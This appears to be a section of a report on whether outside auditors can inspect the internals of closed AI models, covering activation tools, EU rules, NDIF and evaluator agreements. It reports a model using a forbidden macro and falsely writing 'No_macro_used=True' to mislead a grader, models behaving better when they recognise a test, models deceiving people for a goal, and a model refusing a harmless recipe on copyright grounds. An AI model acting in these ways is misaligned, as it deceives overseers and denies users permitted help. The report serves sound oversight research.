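Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and also used them on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, but it published NLAs only for other developers' open models. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Anyone with the transcript could see that the line was false. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations also described the line as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model never wrote that this was its purpose. Outsiders can't check this interpretation because they have neither the model's activations nor the NLA.

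Anthropic can't publish a Claude NLA without releasing altered Claude weights, since both halves are retrained copies of the model. A Claude dictionary wouldn't contain a copy of the model, but outsiders would have no activations to use it on. Anthropic could instead run an NLA on its own machines and return only the explanations, as Neuronpedia does for Llama. That would take a lot of compute, because an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about 500,000 tokens.

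As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have opened such a service, or any other tool that reads activations, for a commercial Claude, GPT or Gemini model. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic shared data on what people and Claude wrote in those conversations, but not on Claude's activations.

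### Ways to get more access

Outsiders can sometimes get more than the ordinary interface offers. The main difference between the routes is who can refuse.

| Route | Who decides | What outsiders see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The developer | Usually answers, sometimes written reasoning and internal documents | Depends on the agreement |
| Government institute | The developer, in practice | Early versions, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Depends on the agreement |
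| EU Code of Practice | A developer that has signed, under the AI Office's supervision | Activations "as appropriate" before release | Their findings, subject to confidentiality and usually a short delay |
| Evaluation by the European Commission | The Commission | Potentially everything, including weights | Little, since experts must protect sensitive information |
| NDIF | NDIF, which chooses the open models it hosts | Activations and gradients of those models | Anything the model's licence allows |

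Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators working under private agreements often get only days of black-box access. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR got more access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published, according to Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. According to the statement on redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

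Such agreements don't rule out public criticism. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about its argument that its models pose a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Evaluators can do useful work of this kind without seeing activations. Goodfire will probably see activations in its new role at OpenAI, though mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

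Government institutes also depend on developers' consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together. In the United States, CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and companies give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to TokenFeed's *The government gets early access to AI*. Reduced safeguards make a model's capabilities easier to test, but they don't by themselves expose its activations.

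### The European rules

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers that sign commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate these models. After considering the risks to the model's security, they must give evaluators adequate access, including to activations, gradients and raw output scores "as appropriate". The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early.

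After a model's release, the code requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This part of the code doesn't mention activations. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

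The words "as appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion. The code recognises three standards of access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. On that reading, a developer could meet the state-of-the-art standard without giving evaluators white-box access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, calls for the state of the art to include access to activations. The definition affects which tools evaluators can make. Grey-box access that included hidden activations would be enough to train a probe or dictionary, but not to fit a Jacobian lens by the standard method.

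The European Commission can demand access to a model whether or not the developer agrees. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it may request for an evaluation, including model weights, source code and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the developer's employees have, and can have the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do.

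With that much access, experts appointed by the Commission could make any of these tools for a closed model. They would have to keep sensitive information confidential, so they probably couldn't publish the tools. Some obvious candidates might also have trouble qualifying, because the Commission must consider shared ownership and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. Goodfire, for example, has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

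The European Commission has started with written questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office is now considering embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, systems and staff for an extended period. It plans an online workshop on them in January 2027. The Commission's *Call for participants* still leaves some basic terms open, including what evaluators may publish and when a developer may redact their findings.

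### A shared service for open models

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already gives outsiders access to activations and gradients, but only for open models. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and researchers can use it free of charge, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The models NDIF lists include Llama 3.1 405B, which few universities could run themselves. A researcher writes an experiment with the NNsight software and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on the model and returns the results.

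Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents the NDIF service as a middle way between closed models and unrestricted downloads. The developer of a closed model could use the same design to let outsiders run approved experiments without giving them the weights, and could limit how much data each experiment returned. No developer appears to offer this to the public.

### Do auditors need to see inside?

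Apollo Research argues that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed passages from the o3 model's reasoning in which the model considered that it might be in a test. The rate of covert actions, a measure of hidden misbehaviour, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that awareness of a test can affect results. Apollo needed to be able to edit o3's reasoning for these experiments, but not its activations.

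Anthropic's own audits are more relevant to activations. When Anthropic suppressed activation directions related to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. It also used probes and a model that turns activations into text, and found signs of unspoken test awareness in Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. If the tools were right about the unspoken cases, a black-box evaluator would have missed them.

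An evaluator without access to a model's activations could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but the model could lie, or could reach a conclusion only when asked. Access to activations may not help much either. In the experiments on open models, prompting usually found planted habits as well as the tools did, and the tools didn't help explain natural ones. However, those experiments didn't check whether a model was behaving well because it had recognised a test, so they don't settle Apollo's main concern.

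Apollo also asks for parity, meaning outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own team unless the developer can show they don't need it. This argument doesn't depend on how good the tools are. If Anthropic cites a steering experiment as evidence about Claude's safety, an outsider needs to be able to steer Claude to check it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists replication testing as one way outsiders can confirm a developer's assessment. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this access, but its argument for parity is sound.

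### Theft, secrecy and misuse

Developers have reason to be careful about sharing activations, which can reveal some of a model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes their weights valuable. As described earlier, an MLP's neurons together output Σ aᵢwᵢ, where the directions wᵢ are stored in the weights. An evaluator who can record both the activations aᵢ and the sum for enough varied tokens can solve for every wᵢ. This takes about as many tokens as there are neurons, far fewer than an ordinary evaluation uses. A developer can block this particular calculation by returning activations from only one point in the model, or only a probe's score.

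Charnock and colleagues also worry that an evaluator who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. They suggest interfaces that hide the weights, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and, where necessary, supervised work on the developer's premises. These measures take staff time, and some of the more ambitious technical ones are not yet practical for large models.

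The risk from versions without safeguards is real. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, after it had relied too heavily on a third party's test environment to contain Claude. The incidents are a reason to isolate such tests properly, but a weaker reason to withhold activations from an evaluator who only reads them. An evaluator who can also steer a model, however, may be able to weaken its refusals.

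Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. The Code of Practice therefore bars developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission. Most of these concerns are reasons to control access carefully, not to refuse it, since developers already trust many of their own employees with the same information.

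### Open models as stand-ins

Most researchers will never get this kind of access, so they study open models and hope that the results apply to closed ones. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses a more modest version of this idea, testing "proxy" models that are available earlier than the final model and similar enough to it, but calls the definition of similarity an open scientific question. Applying findings about Llama to Claude is a much larger extrapolation.

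A tool built for one model doesn't work on another, because its directions refer to the first model's internal numbers. The method for building it transfers better. For example, Anthropic's NLAs had similar reconstruction scores on Claude and on open models, and their output contained made-up details on both.

Findings about the internals of closed models don't always replicate clearly in open-weight models. Llama and Qwen have counterparts to the "misaligned persona" feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. Anthropic found evidence that Claude works out an intermediate step before the answer, but Nanda found less clear evidence of this in Qwen3.6 27B.

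In both cases the developer studied its closed model first, and outsiders then looked for the same thing in open models. An auditor of a closed model needs to reason from open models to the closed one. No published study seems to have tested that inference by finding something inside an open model, predicting that a closed model would have it too, and then having someone with access check.

Apollo reports that Llama 3.1 405B and four closed models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were all capable of deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. Anyone with access to NDIF can examine the Llama model's activations while it does this, so it is a reasonable model in which to look for the mechanism behind the deception. However, the same behaviour in Claude could have a different cause.

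For now, open models are most useful for finding behaviors to test for in closed ones. For example, the feature that made gpt-oss-20b refuse a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds gives outsiders a reason to test whether OpenAI's commercial models also refuse harmless requests over copyright. They need only the ordinary interface to do this. If the commercial models do refuse such requests, outsiders have found a real fault, whether or not those models share the feature.

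To test the internal explanation as well, outsiders could first publish their method and the predictions they drew from open models. The developer, or an evaluator with access, could then run the same experiment on the closed model and publish the result without releasing the model's activations. For a lie-detection probe, the developer or evaluator would train a new probe by the same method and report how many known lies it caught and how many honest answers it wrongly flagged.
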